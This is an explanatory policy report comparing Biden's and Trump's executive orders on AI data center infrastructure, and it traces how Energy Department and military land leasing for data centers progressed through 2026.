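# Continuity of US federal AI infrastructure policy from Biden to Trump

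## The two presidents' policies and how one followed the other

Since 2024, US presidents from both major parties have tried to speed up construction of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal land to companies that would build data centers for the most advanced AI, and told other agencies to speed up permits and power connections. President Donald Trump revoked that order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Trump's order also offers federal land and faster permits, but it contains none of Biden's requirements on clean power, labor standards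 or AI safety.

### Why AI needs data centers, and what Washington controls

Models like the one behind ChatGPT learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers as they process huge amounts of text and other data. This training uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and answering users' questions afterwards takes more chips. The chips need a building with cooling, fast data links and a very large, steady supply of electricity. Biden's officials envisioned sites that would each draw around a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

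The Energy Department expected data centers' share of US electricity use to rise from about 4.4% in 2023 to between 7 and 12% by 2028, according to the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), which Biden's staff released on the same day as Order 14141. Wells Fargo expected AI's electricity use to grow about eightyfold between 2024 and 2030, while the Electric Power Research Institute expected electricity use by all data centers to slightly more than double. The White House attributed the differences between forecasts partly to companies' secrecy about their plans for training new models.

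New power supply also takes years to build and connect. Generating projects that came online in 2023 had typically taken five years from requesting a grid connection, compared with less than two years for projects built between 2000 and 2007. A new transmission line and a full federal environmental study each took about four years, and a permit to build near protected wetlands took up to two, though a company could pursue several of these at once. But cloud companies were asking utilities for hundreds of megawatts within one to three years.

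Most US data centers stand on private land, and the federal government does not license them as data centers. States and localities control zoning. Private spending on data center construction doubled in the two years before Order 14141 without any federal site program. The federal government has more limited influence through the land it owns, the loans, grants and tax credits it can offer, and the permits it issues under laws such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. It also applies the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. Transmission lines that serve a private data center may need such a study.

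Leasing federal land is a federal agency action, so a developer who moves from a private site to a federal one may need a NEPA review that the private site would have avoided. An offer of federal land is much less useful to a company in a hurry unless it comes with faster review, which helps explain why each president included both land and faster review in a single executive order.

### Executive orders, and the steps from an order to a lease

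An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to federal agencies. It has the force of law only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president the power in question (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). A president can therefore order the Energy Department to lease land that a statute already allows it to lease, but cannot use an order to create a new leasing power or to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

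An executive order stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or Congress or a president changes or revokes it. A new president can do this alone by signing another order, unless Congress has written the old one into statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one example through four presidencies. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement, George W. Bush restored it, and Barack Obama revoked it again. Outgoing presidents still sign late orders to secure a policy or a legacy. Ed Gillespie, an adviser to the younger Bush, said of one order that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" it. Trump left Biden's Order 14141 in effect for six months before repealing it.

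Revoking Order 14141 withdrew its instructions to the military and the Energy Department, but both kept their power to lease land because that power comes from statutes. The military leases land under section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code, which Trump cites in Order 14318. The Energy Department relies on the Atomic Energy Act, among other laws.

After a president issues an order, an agency takes several steps before anything is built. It may begin with a request for information (RFI), which asks companies and the public for facts and views before the agency offers anything. It then issues a solicitation, a formal invitation to submit competing proposals, in this case for leases of federal land. Finally, it chooses among the proposals and settles lease terms with the winner. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025)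 listed 16 sites and stated that it "does not constitute a solicitation". The department was willing to consider these sites but had not yet decided to change the use of any of them.

### From the AI safety order to the site deals

| Date | President | Action |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden | Order 14110, on AI safety |
| September 12, 2024 | Biden | White House task force on AI data centers |
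| October 24, 2024 | Biden | National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) |
| January 14, 2025 | Biden | Order 14141, on AI infrastructure |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump | Revocation of Order 14110; two energy orders, 14154 and 14156 |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump | Order 14179, on AI leadership |
| April 3, 2025 | Trump | Energy Department request for information |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump | AI Action Plan; Order 14318, which revokes Order 14141 |
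| 2026 | Trump | Main deals between agencies and developers for federal sites |

Biden's first large step on AI was the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which described AI's potential for "both promise and peril" and listed fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security among the harms irresponsible use could cause. The order had little to do with construction.

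Data centers became a separate policy subject in September 2024, when White House officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, senior people from the large cloud companies, and several power companies. The White House (2024) announced a task force under its economic and national security staff and the deputy chief of staff's office. The Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates permits for large projects, would agree on timetables with developers. The Energy Department would direct developers to loans, grants and tax credits for clean power, and the Army Corps of Engineers would look for existing general permits that data centers could use. Axios' *Biden team looks to ease AI-climate collision* (2024) presented the package mainly as an attempt to stop data centers from undercutting US climate goals. Permit timetables, federal finance and Army Corps permits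 all reappear in Trump's order of July 2025, so some of what the two presidents' policies share predates Biden's Order 14141.

The next month, Biden issued NSM-25, his directive on AI and national security. Among other things, it called for a study of how competitive the US private sector was in AI. The January 2025 paper on power and permits was part of the response.

Biden issued Order 14141 very late in his term. He gave the Defense and Energy Departments until February 28, 2025 to each name at least three possible sites for data centers, which he wanted running at full capacity by the end of 2027. The first deadline fell more than five weeks after Trump's inauguration, so Biden's officials could do almost none of the work.

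Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). By his own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, he rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at that signing. The list includes an order from as late as January 16 but not Order 14141.

Revoking the safety order, Order 14110, did not by itself undo what agencies had done under it. Three days later, Trump issued Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed three senior advisers to review every action agencies had taken under Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed the new policy. Trump also ordered changes to two White House budget office memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI, and asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.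 Order 14141 remained in force, but some of the security standards that Biden wanted in the leases were to draw on guidelines written under the revoked Order 14110.

Trump signed the energy orders on the same first day. In Order 14156, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025), he cited the demand for energy "to power the next generation of technology" as one reason for declaring it. He extended the emergency for another year in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). In Order 14154, *Unleashing American Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), he revoked a series of Biden's climate orders, froze spending under two of Biden's main infrastructure and energy laws pending review, and began the process of repealing the government-wide NEPA regulations.

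The Energy Department's request for information followed in April. *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) presented the request as carrying out Trump's orders on AI and energy. It did not mention Order 14141, although the department's target of operation by the end of 2027 matched Biden's. The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, the day Trump signed Order 14318, which revoked Order 14141 in a single sentence without explanation.

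### How the administrations differed on AI risk and on climate

Biden wanted the country to build advanced AI quickly and also test it. Companies on federal sites would have had to work with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to assess their models for national security and other significant risks. Trump treated most of this oversight as an obstacle. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described his repeal of Biden's policy as ending an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

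The two presidents differed more on climate. Biden wanted a power sector free of carbon pollution by 2035 and saw data centers as customers that could pay for new clean plants. Trump's Order 14156 defines energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and hydropower, but not wind or solar. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Prioritizes Fossil Fuel Development and Rolls Back Climate Action* lists stopping wind farms on federal lands and waters among the purposes of his first-day energy orders. Both presidents supported nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric power.

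### Aim, tools and conditions

Whether the policy continued depends on which part one examines: the aim (what the government wants from the data centers), the tools (what it offers or does to get them built) or the conditions (what a developer must accept in return). A new president can keep any one of these and discard the others.

The two presidents' stated aims look similar. When he signed Order 14141, Biden said in a White House statement, "We will not let America be out-built". Trump's policy in Order 14179 is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". But Biden also aimed to speed the move to clean energy. He described the leases as a way to do this and made leadership in clean power one of his order's five principles. The clean-power rule for developers was both a condition of the lease and a means to an end that Trump rejected. Observers could fairly describe the change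 in 2025 as either the same aim with fewer conditions or the loss of one of two aims.

Trump kept Biden's policies of offering federal land and speeding up permits, but widened the permit policy. Biden concentrated on permits for federal sites. Trump's Executive Order 14318 also covers projects on private land, including those that add more than 100 megawatts of electrical load or whose sponsors commit at least $500 million. The two presidents differed more on funding. Biden required developers on federal sites to pay every cost, including the agencies' environmental reviews, whereas Trump told the Commerce Department to set up financial support that could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

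The two presidents' policies differ most visibly in the conditions they set for developers. Biden's Order 14141 called for lease terms on new clean power, security and the testing of models, and made plans for high labor standards a factor in choosing developers. Trump's order has no comparable conditions. Agencies can still write such terms into leases without a presidential order, so only the leases will show how many of Biden's conditions were lost. In its April 2025 request, the Department of Energy had already suggested that developers might bear all the costs of construction and grid upgrades, much as Biden had wanted.

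Trump began his term by repealing Biden's work in bulk and later repealed this order too, yet his officials kept offering land and faster permits. There are several possible explanations. Both administrations may have held the race assumption, the belief that the US must out-build a rival, chiefly China, in AI. Some officials may also have expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, within a few years. This AGI-imminence belief would make the matter far more urgent, but officials could worry about China without it. Institutional momentum may also have played a part, since staff, legal powers, sites and programs already in motion can sustain a policy whatever new leaders believe. Or companies may have wanted land, power and quick permits from whoever was in office.

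More than one of these explanations could be true, and under any of them the offers of land should continue, but the details should differ. If momentum was the cause, the same sites, people and deadlines should reappear. If company demand was the cause, the parts that developers valued should have survived and the parts that cost them money should have gone. If the cause was a belief that AGI was near, officials should have paid special attention to the data centers that train the most advanced models, and perhaps been willing to give up other things to have them sooner.

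## Energy Department land: from Biden's order to the first leases

Biden gave agencies less than six months in Executive Order 14141 to find federal sites for AI data centers, hold a competition and name the winners. Trump's Energy Department at first kept Biden's final deadlines, then fell far behind them. By December 2026 it had leased at least one parcel for an AI data center, 189 acres in southern Ohio, and had chosen developers to negotiate for sites in Kentucky and South Carolina.

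### The timetable in Order 14141

Biden told the Energy and Defense Departments to identify at least three sites each by February 28, 2025, "if possible", for frontier AI data centers and clean power plants to serve them. A frontier data center was one able to develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. The order, which the Federal Register printed on January 17, listed ten features that officials should look for. Several had to do with speed, such as nearby high-voltage lines, fast data links, suitable ground and few restrictions on land use. Officials were also to prefer sites close to communities that wanted a data center, and areas where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average.

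Each department then had to decide whether each site was available and whether the department could legally lease it. Biden called a site that passed this check "cleared" but set no deadline for the check. The departments could seek proposals only for cleared sites, "if any", so a department that had cleared none by the end of March would have had nothing to offer and, arguably, would have broken no rule. The next administration could therefore slow the process without openly defying the order, which was still in force.

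The solicitations were due by March 31 and were to close within 30 days. Applicants would name the site they wanted and submit plans for construction, financing and decommissioning. They would also describe the frontier AI training they planned to do there, their labor standards and their security measures.

The departments had to announce any winners by June 30. Biden listed 16 factors for them to weigh, including an applicant's funding and building experience, the skill of its AI scientists, and how choosing it would affect competition in AI. He also wanted at least one winner to be a group of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified group applied and the departments judged this to be in the public interest.

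Winning would only have allowed a developer to apply for a lease and the federal permits needed to build. The departments had until the same date, June 30, to set the application process and the lease terms. A developer could own the buildings on the site but would pay fair market value for the use of the land. The lease would set targets of starting construction by January 1, 2026, and reaching full capacity by December 31, 2027.

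The schedule was tightest in the second half of 2025. Agencies and winners would have had six months to settle the leases, finish the environmental reviews and complete the permits, when a full environmental study typically took about four years. Building a gigawatt-scale data center and new clean power for it in two years was also ambitious. Biden made the construction dates targets and subjected them to other legal requirements, so his own officials might well have missed them. Since nobody ever tried to carry out Biden's plan in full, comparisons with Trump's results should allow for that possibility.

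### From 16 sites to four

Trump's Energy Department published its list of 16 possible sites on April 3, 2025, only three days after the March 31 deadline Biden had set. Biden had wanted agencies to publish their sites in solicitations, but the department published its list in a request for information and asked for responses by May 7.

The department hoped construction would begin by the end of 2025 and the sites would start operating by the end of 2027. The construction target was a day earlier than Biden's. The operating target was looser, because a developer could meet it by switching on part of a site, whereas Biden had wanted full capacity by then. The match suggests that officials may have taken the dates from Order 14141, which still applied to them, but an administration in a hurry could also have picked the same round dates for itself.

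The Trump administration was less specific than Biden about how the land would be used. Biden had wanted each applicant to explain what frontier training it would do. In its April announcement, the Department of Energy cited the growing demand for data centers and did not mention frontier models. Officials who expected AGI soon would have had a reason to keep Biden's requirement.

On July 24, 2025, the day after Trump revoked Order 14141, the department narrowed its list to four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Officials presented the choice as support for Trump's new permitting order, Order 14318. But they had received the companies' responses in May, so they probably did most of the selection work while Biden's order was still in force. In *DOE Announces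 Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), the department promised solicitations in the coming months and said that it could select partners by the end of the year and might consider other sites.

That schedule left little chance of meeting the April one, under which construction would begin by the end of 2025. The department would not choose its partners until then, and lease talks and environmental reviews still had to follow.

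Biden had asked the Energy and Defense Departments to coordinate their solicitations and issue them by a single date. The Energy Department instead ran a separate competition for each site. It opened the first, for Idaho, on September 8 and gave companies 60 days to apply. It also issued the request for Savannah River in September. On October 27 it asked for proposals for Oak Ridge, due December 1, and in November it asked for offers for Paducah, due January 30, 2026.

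| Step | Biden's date in Order 14141 | Target of Trump's Energy Department | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify sites | February 28, 2025 | None announced | 16 sites published on April 3, 2025; four chosen on July 24 |
| Issue solicitations | March 31, 2025 | "Coming months", as of July 2025 | September to November 2025 |
| Choose developers | June 30, 2025 | End of 2025 | Portsmouth announced on March 20, 2026; Savannah River on July 20; Paducah on July 29 |
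| Start construction | January 1, 2026 | End of 2025 | Groundbreaking ceremony at Portsmouth on March 20, 2026; in November, the county still expected construction to begin in 2026 |
| Begin operating | Full capacity by December 31, 2027 | First operation by the end of 2027 | First phases at Portsmouth and Paducah expected in 2028; completion expected in 2031 or 2032 |

The program was more than five months behind Biden's schedule when the first solicitation came out, and choosing developers added to the delay. Biden had allowed three months from opening the competition to naming winners, but the Energy Department took about eight months at Paducah and ten at Savannah River.

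Officials and companies have often announced these projects before signing leases. A developer that the department selects wins only the right to negotiate a lease, and the talks can fail. A signed lease lets the developer use the land on agreed terms, but the federal government still owns it.

### Idaho and Oak Ridge: no developer

The Idaho competition offered by far the most land. Idaho National Laboratory is the government's main nuclear energy research center, and the department had identified about 44,000 acres of federal land there for AI projects. Developers would build, operate and eventually dismantle their projects entirely at their own expense. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) gave priority to applicants who would combine a data center with newer energy technology, such as advanced reactors, enhanced geothermal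 systems or underground cold storage.

The department planned to announce its selection on December 19, 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), but it does not appear to have announced one. It may still do so, because it accepts applications on a rolling basis after the first deadline. Idaho's preference for newer energy sources may have made it harder to find a developer who could build quickly, though the department has not publicly said that energy is why Idaho has no winner. The projects that have advanced elsewhere all plan to start with natural gas or existing grid power.

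In October 2025, the department offered two federal parcels at Oak Ridge. One was a 95-acre tract west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The other covered 150 acres at a former uranium enrichment complex and included 83 acres of the Manhattan Project National Historical Park. Companies from several industries attended an online briefing, and the department received proposals. In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was turning the proposals down for now.

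Ben Williams, a spokesman for the department's cleanup office at Oak Ridge, told Pounds that the department would focus on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio. He gave no other reason, and said the department had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge. Two nearby counties had adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, but these do not apply in the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning rules. Pounds reported no link between the moratoriums and the department's decision.

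The decision at Oak Ridge suggests that company interest was not enough to keep a site in the program. The department had land, a stated policy of leasing it and companies willing to bid, but chose to put its effort elsewhere. Williams's explanation also implies that the department could negotiate only a limited number of leases at once. Biden's plan would have tested that limit much sooner, since it called for at least three Energy Department sites in a single round.

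### Savannah River and Paducah: developers but no confirmed lease

The Savannah River Site is a 310-square-mile federal complex where the government produced plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for those weapons, ran the competition there. On July 20, 2026, it chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center with its own power plant. NNSA (2026) said the selection "does not constitute a final lease award" and that any agreement would still need permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals.

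Amentum's partner for the computing side of the project is DC BLOX, a digital infrastructure company, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). NNSA did not name a company that would use the data center or give an acreage or opening date. Savannah River is the least advanced of the projects that have a developer.

Paducah is further along. The government-owned plant in western Kentucky enriched uranium for weapons and power stations for decades before it closed in 2013. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the department expects to finish cleaning up the site in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah*, the department would judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability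 and detailed permitting plans.

On July 29, 2026, the Department of Energy announced that it had chosen two companies. Brookfield, a New York investment firm with more than $1 trillion in assets, would lease the land and develop and run the data center. NextEra Energy, a Florida power company, would supply electricity from new gas plants and batteries. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) described a 1.8-gigawatt campus and more than $100 billion in private investment.

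That investment figure is uncertain. NextEra Energy's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026) also called Paducah a $100 billion project. But in the same press release, Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, called the site "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure", which could mean that Brookfield would spend some of the money elsewhere.

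The department expects construction to end in 2031, while the companies give 2032 for the full campus. The Energy Mag's *NextEra, Brookfield Plan $100B AI Data Center at Former Kentucky Nuclear Site* (2026) reported that the first part should open in 2028. All three dates are later than the end of 2027, by which time Biden had wanted sites at full capacity and Trump's officials had wanted them to begin operating.

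Officials have sometimes described the Paducah land as already leased. The Department of Energy's August 4 post, *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026), placed the campus on about 785 acres of "leased land". A week earlier, NextEra had said the project was still "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation". Williams's remark that the department was working to complete and sign its leases came three weeks after the post. The department does not appear to have announced a signed lease with Brookfield since then.

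The same distinction appears in the department's own notices about Paducah. The Department of Energy's *CX-270971* (2026), a notice from May, covers 785 acres that the department "plans to lease". Its *CX-271063* (2026), a notice from April, covers a separate parcel of about 100 acres for which the department "has executed a lease agreement". That parcel's tenant is General Matter, a nuclear fuel company, and the land is not for a data center.

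In the May notice, the department said it would base the planned lease mainly on the Hall Amendment, which lets it lease out some of its property, and on its rules for transferring land at nuclear sites for economic development. Neither depends on an executive order, so the two presidents' orders mattered mainly because they made data centers a priority use of the land.

The department also has a reason to lease the land that is unrelated to AI. Its American Energy Hubs initiative, which includes Paducah and Portsmouth, aims to bring industry to former nuclear sites during their cleanup. Paducah's old plant needed a great deal of electricity, and it left behind transmission capacity, water systems, roads and data links that a new developer can use. Several of these were on Biden's list of desirable features, but almost any data center developer would want them, so the overlap is weak evidence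 that Trump's officials worked from Biden's criteria.

Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said he had lobbied Energy Secretary Chris Wright for the project after hearing strong support from state and local officials. Biden's order had favored sites near communities that wanted data centers, and in this case local leaders and Trump's department both wanted the project.

It is less clear who will use the computers. Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) described the project as still in its early stages and said the data center was expected to serve the most advanced American AI companies, but named none. The data center will stand on the federal site, but the partners have not decided where to put the power plants, which may go on other land nearby.

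### Portsmouth: a signed lease beside a larger private site

None of the four sites chosen in July 2025 appears to have a signed data center lease. The lease the department has confirmed is at Portsmouth, another former uranium enrichment plant, near Piketon in southern Ohio. Portsmouth was not one of the four, and its project is more than five times the size of Paducah's.

The Energy and Commerce Departments announced the Portsmouth project on March 20, 2026. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, would develop 10 gigawatts of data centers there, along with gas plants to power them. Officials had cited competitions when they announced their choices for Savannah River and Paducah, but they mentioned none for Portsmouth. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) instead linked part of the project to Trump's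 trade and investment agreement with Japan, which had already provided $33.3 billion for the gas plants.

The deal's origin makes it harder to see as a continuation of Biden's policy. The Energy Department leased its land to a private developer, as Biden had also wanted to do, but part of the deal came out of trade negotiations with Japan, which were not part of Order 14141. Biden's site program might explain why the department was ready to offer the land, but it does much less to explain why SoftBank came with a 10-gigawatt plan.

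According to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), the department was leasing federal land at the Portsmouth plant to a company affiliated with SB Energy, which would also help pay to speed up the cleanup. Officials and executives broke ground on the day of the announcement. The department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) listed the first phase as covering 189 acres of the federal site and described the lease as a way to speed up development.

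By late April, the department was describing the lease as complete. The Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026) stated that Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC "has leased" about 189 acres for "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Cloud data centers". The acreage is the "Batch 1" portion of a phased lease, which may explain why Williams still spoke in August of completing and signing leases at Portsmouth. The department had probably signed for the first parcel and was negotiating over others, although he could also have meant that part of the first agreement was unfinished.

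A tenant at Portsmouth would be permitted to use the leased land for ordinary cloud services as well as for the frontier AI data centers Biden had in mind.

Much of the planned campus lies outside the federal site. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, a request for help with federal permits, describes a 10-gigawatt complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the department's property. The company asked for help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit for that land but for no permitting support from the Energy Department. Baxtel's trade directory entry *SB Energy* lists the whole campus at 3,700 acres, partly on the old plant site and partly on private farmland. By that figure, the first federal parcel is about 5% of the campus, though later phases of the lease could raise the share.

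Describing Portsmouth simply as a 10-gigawatt data center on federal land, as some of the first announcements did, is therefore misleading. If most of the buildings go up on farmland, the federal lease will have played a smaller direct part in the largest project associated with the program. The federal land may still have helped attract the project by giving SB Energy a first parcel, a connection to an existing industrial site and the support of two federal departments. Bill Fehrman, the head of the power company AEP, said the investment would not have been possible without the partnership between the administration, SoftBank and AEP. But he had an interest in praising the deal, and he was speaking of the partnership as a whole, not the federal land.

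OpenAI became the main customer in August 2026, when it agreed to lease about 8 of the 10 gigawatts from SB Energy, which would build, own and operate the data centers. Baxtel reports that SB Energy subsidiaries and an OpenAI affiliate signed 20-year leases for 17 buildings, one lease for each. These are private contracts for buildings, so they do not show that the Energy Department has leased out any land beyond the 189 acres.

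*OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) found it unclear whether OpenAI's first data centers would be on federal land. SB Energy's applications to Ohio's environmental regulator covered several data centers and power plants on a little over 1,000 acres of private land, which the company had options to buy. It planned to start construction there in October. OpenAI expected the first 800 megawatts, powered mostly from the existing grid, in 2028 and the rest by 2032. The chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide credit support for the project.

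Portsmouth now has a federal lease for its first parcel, a major AI company as its tenant, and a large amount of promised private and Japanese money. No other site in the program has all three. In late November, Portsmouth still had no agreement with its local government. Pike County (2026) published proposed terms on November 18 for a campus of up to 17 buildings on several thousand acres "at and around" the old plant, and asked residents to comment before it reached a final deal with SB Energy.

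Under those terms, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay schools and local governments $1.5 billion if it built all 17 buildings. It would owe $120 million of that in the first few years even if no building had opened, and the rest would depend on how many buildings it completed. With six weeks left in 2026, county officials expected construction to begin that year.

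## Military bases and public land

Order 14141 directed the Defense Department, like the Energy Department, to find land, hold a competition and lease sites for frontier AI data centers. The military opened its first competition later than the Energy Department but has offered more sites. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the Air Force and the Army invited bids for sites on 16 bases, and the Army chose developers to negotiate for two of them, in Texas and Utah. Trump also opened Interior Department land to data centers, whereas Biden had wanted that land for clean power plants.

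### How an enhanced use lease works

An enhanced use lease lets a private company build on land that the military wants to keep but does not need for now. Section 2667 of title 10 of the U.S. Code allows the secretary of a military department to grant such a lease if the secretary considers it advantageous to the United States and sets terms that promote national defense or the public interest.

By default, such a lease lasts no more than five years, and the military can revoke it at any time. Few companies would invest billions of dollars under those terms. The secretary can waive either term by finding that a lease that is longer or harder to revoke would promote national defense or the public interest. In January 2026, the Army offered data center developers 50-year leases.

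The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026) invited companies to finance, design, build, operate and dismantle data centers on four bases, then restore the land to its earlier condition. Each project had to be viable without any contribution from the Army, "monetary or otherwise". Biden's order had also called for developers to bear all costs, including decommissioning, and the Army's terms kept this part of his plan even though Trump had revoked the order.

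In return, the military receives at least the fair market value of the lease, in cash or in kind. For its January offer, the Army planned to set that value through its own appraisal. Payment in kind can include repairs, new buildings, electricity, or services related to what the tenant does on the land, and a military branch can receive some of these benefits at a different base. A share of a data center's computing power could plausibly count as such a service, so the Army could obtain it without spending cash. The lease cannot commit the military to pay more than $500,000 a year, so a branch that wanted to buy more than that from the tenant would need a separate contract.

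The military also remains responsible for the environmental review. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* says officials will choose a developer, approve a preliminary scope of work and then decide what kind of NEPA review the project needs, completing that review before they sign the lease. A company can therefore win the competition without knowing whether it faces a full environmental study. For the Army, the Corps of Engineers negotiates the leases and provides expertise on the reviews.

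*Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, says that before making land available, the Defense and Energy Departments must also weigh the site's military or other mission, existing land use plans, and the interests of local communities and tribes. Officials must do this even if a president tells them to hurry.

### From Biden's deadlines to the secretary's judgment

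Biden set the Defense Department the same deadlines as the Energy Department, with competitions for leases due to open by the end of March 2025. He also told the Defense Department to lead a broad environmental review of AI data centers with four other departments, and to finish it when the competitions closed or soon afterwards. The Defense Department had a year to issue rules on protecting computer hardware at data centers on its bases, with penalties for violations. The Energy Department would then impose substantially the same rules at its own sites.

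Trump replaced all this with a single sentence in section 9(b) of Order 14318. Under it, the defense secretary is to identify sites and lease land "as and when the Secretary of Defense deems it necessary or desirable". Trump set no date or minimum number of sites. He kept the requirement to hold competitions but no longer required the data centers to be capable of frontier AI work. The leases are instead to support the department's "energy, workforce, and mission needs".

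A defense secretary could probably lease no land and still claim to be following Trump's order. Biden's order allowed nearly as much delay, but it set dates, so Congress, companies and the press could have seen how late the Defense Department was.

The department does not appear to have opened any competition while Order 14141 was in force. The Air Force opened the first on October 15, 2025, 12 weeks after Trump signed his order and more than six months after Biden's deadline. The Air Force had started preparing before Trump's order.

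Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* reported that the Air Force had studied possible locations since early 2025, following a January order in which Trump told the defense secretary to "identify suitable sites on military installations". The quoted words come from Trump's July order, but the January 2025 order that told the defense secretary to find data center sites was Biden's Order 14141. The magazine may have confused two of Trump's orders, but its account of the timing suggests that the Air Force began its search in response to Biden's order. If so, staff carried on with the task after the president who assigned it had left office, and later presented the result as the new president's policy. The Air Force credits only Trump's Orders 14179 and 14318.

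### What the Air Force offered

| Date | Service | What it sought | Bases | Length of lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2025 | Air Force | Bids for data centers | Arnold, Davis-Monthan, Edwards, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, Robins | Up to 50 years |
| January 2026 | Army | Bids for data centers | Fort Bliss, Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Dugway Proving Ground | 50 years |
| February 17, 2026 | Air Force | Information on data centers | Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson, Clear (all in Alaska) | No lease offered yet |
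| June 15, 2026 | Army | Bids for power plants | Several Army bases | Typically 50 years at first |
| November 19, 2026 | Army | Bids for power plants, preferably with data centers | Blue Grass, Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Lewis-McChord, Pine Bluff, Sierra, Tooele | 25 years, with a possible extension |

The Air Force offered about 3,100 acres across five bases in Tennessee, Arizona, California, New Jersey and Georgia. According to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*, projects had to be worth more than $500 million and need at least 100 megawatts. Trump's order sets the same two thresholds, though a project can qualify for faster permits by meeting either one. Air Force officials seem to have taken the terms of the offer from the order.

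The U.S. Air Force said data centers on its bases would mainly serve commercial customers and that it neither required nor guaranteed any military use. It wanted payment for the land and, if a developer built a dedicated power source, the right of first refusal on that power during a grid outage. It also offered to move a base's fence where possible so that construction workers and operators would not have to pass through military security every day.

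Bidders had 30 days, the same limit Biden had set for his competitions, and the Air Force planned to approve its selections by January 12, 2026. A month after that date, it issued a request for information, *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska*, to help officials decide whether to hold a formal competition there.

By the summer of 2026, most of the military's data center projects beyond the Army's first two were still in bidding or evaluation and had no contracts, according to *以土地换算力* ("Trading Land for Computing Power"), a Chinese report by 李 that drew partly on the Financial Times.

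### Fort Bliss and Dugway

The Army's January offer was more openly commercial. Its stated objective was "to maximize the financial return" from land the Army was not using. The notice did not mention frontier AI or a race with China. It did allow the Army to accept a bid that was not the most lucrative, so officials could consider other benefits. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that these would be the first enhanced use leases for data centers on Army bases.

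On March 26, 2026, two months after the notice, the Army announced that it had chosen two companies to negotiate exclusively for leases (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). It chose the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, near El Paso, Texas, and CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Their position was much like that of the developers the Energy Department chose for Savannah River and Paducah. The Army described the deals as "not yet final" and does not appear to have announced a signed lease for either base since.

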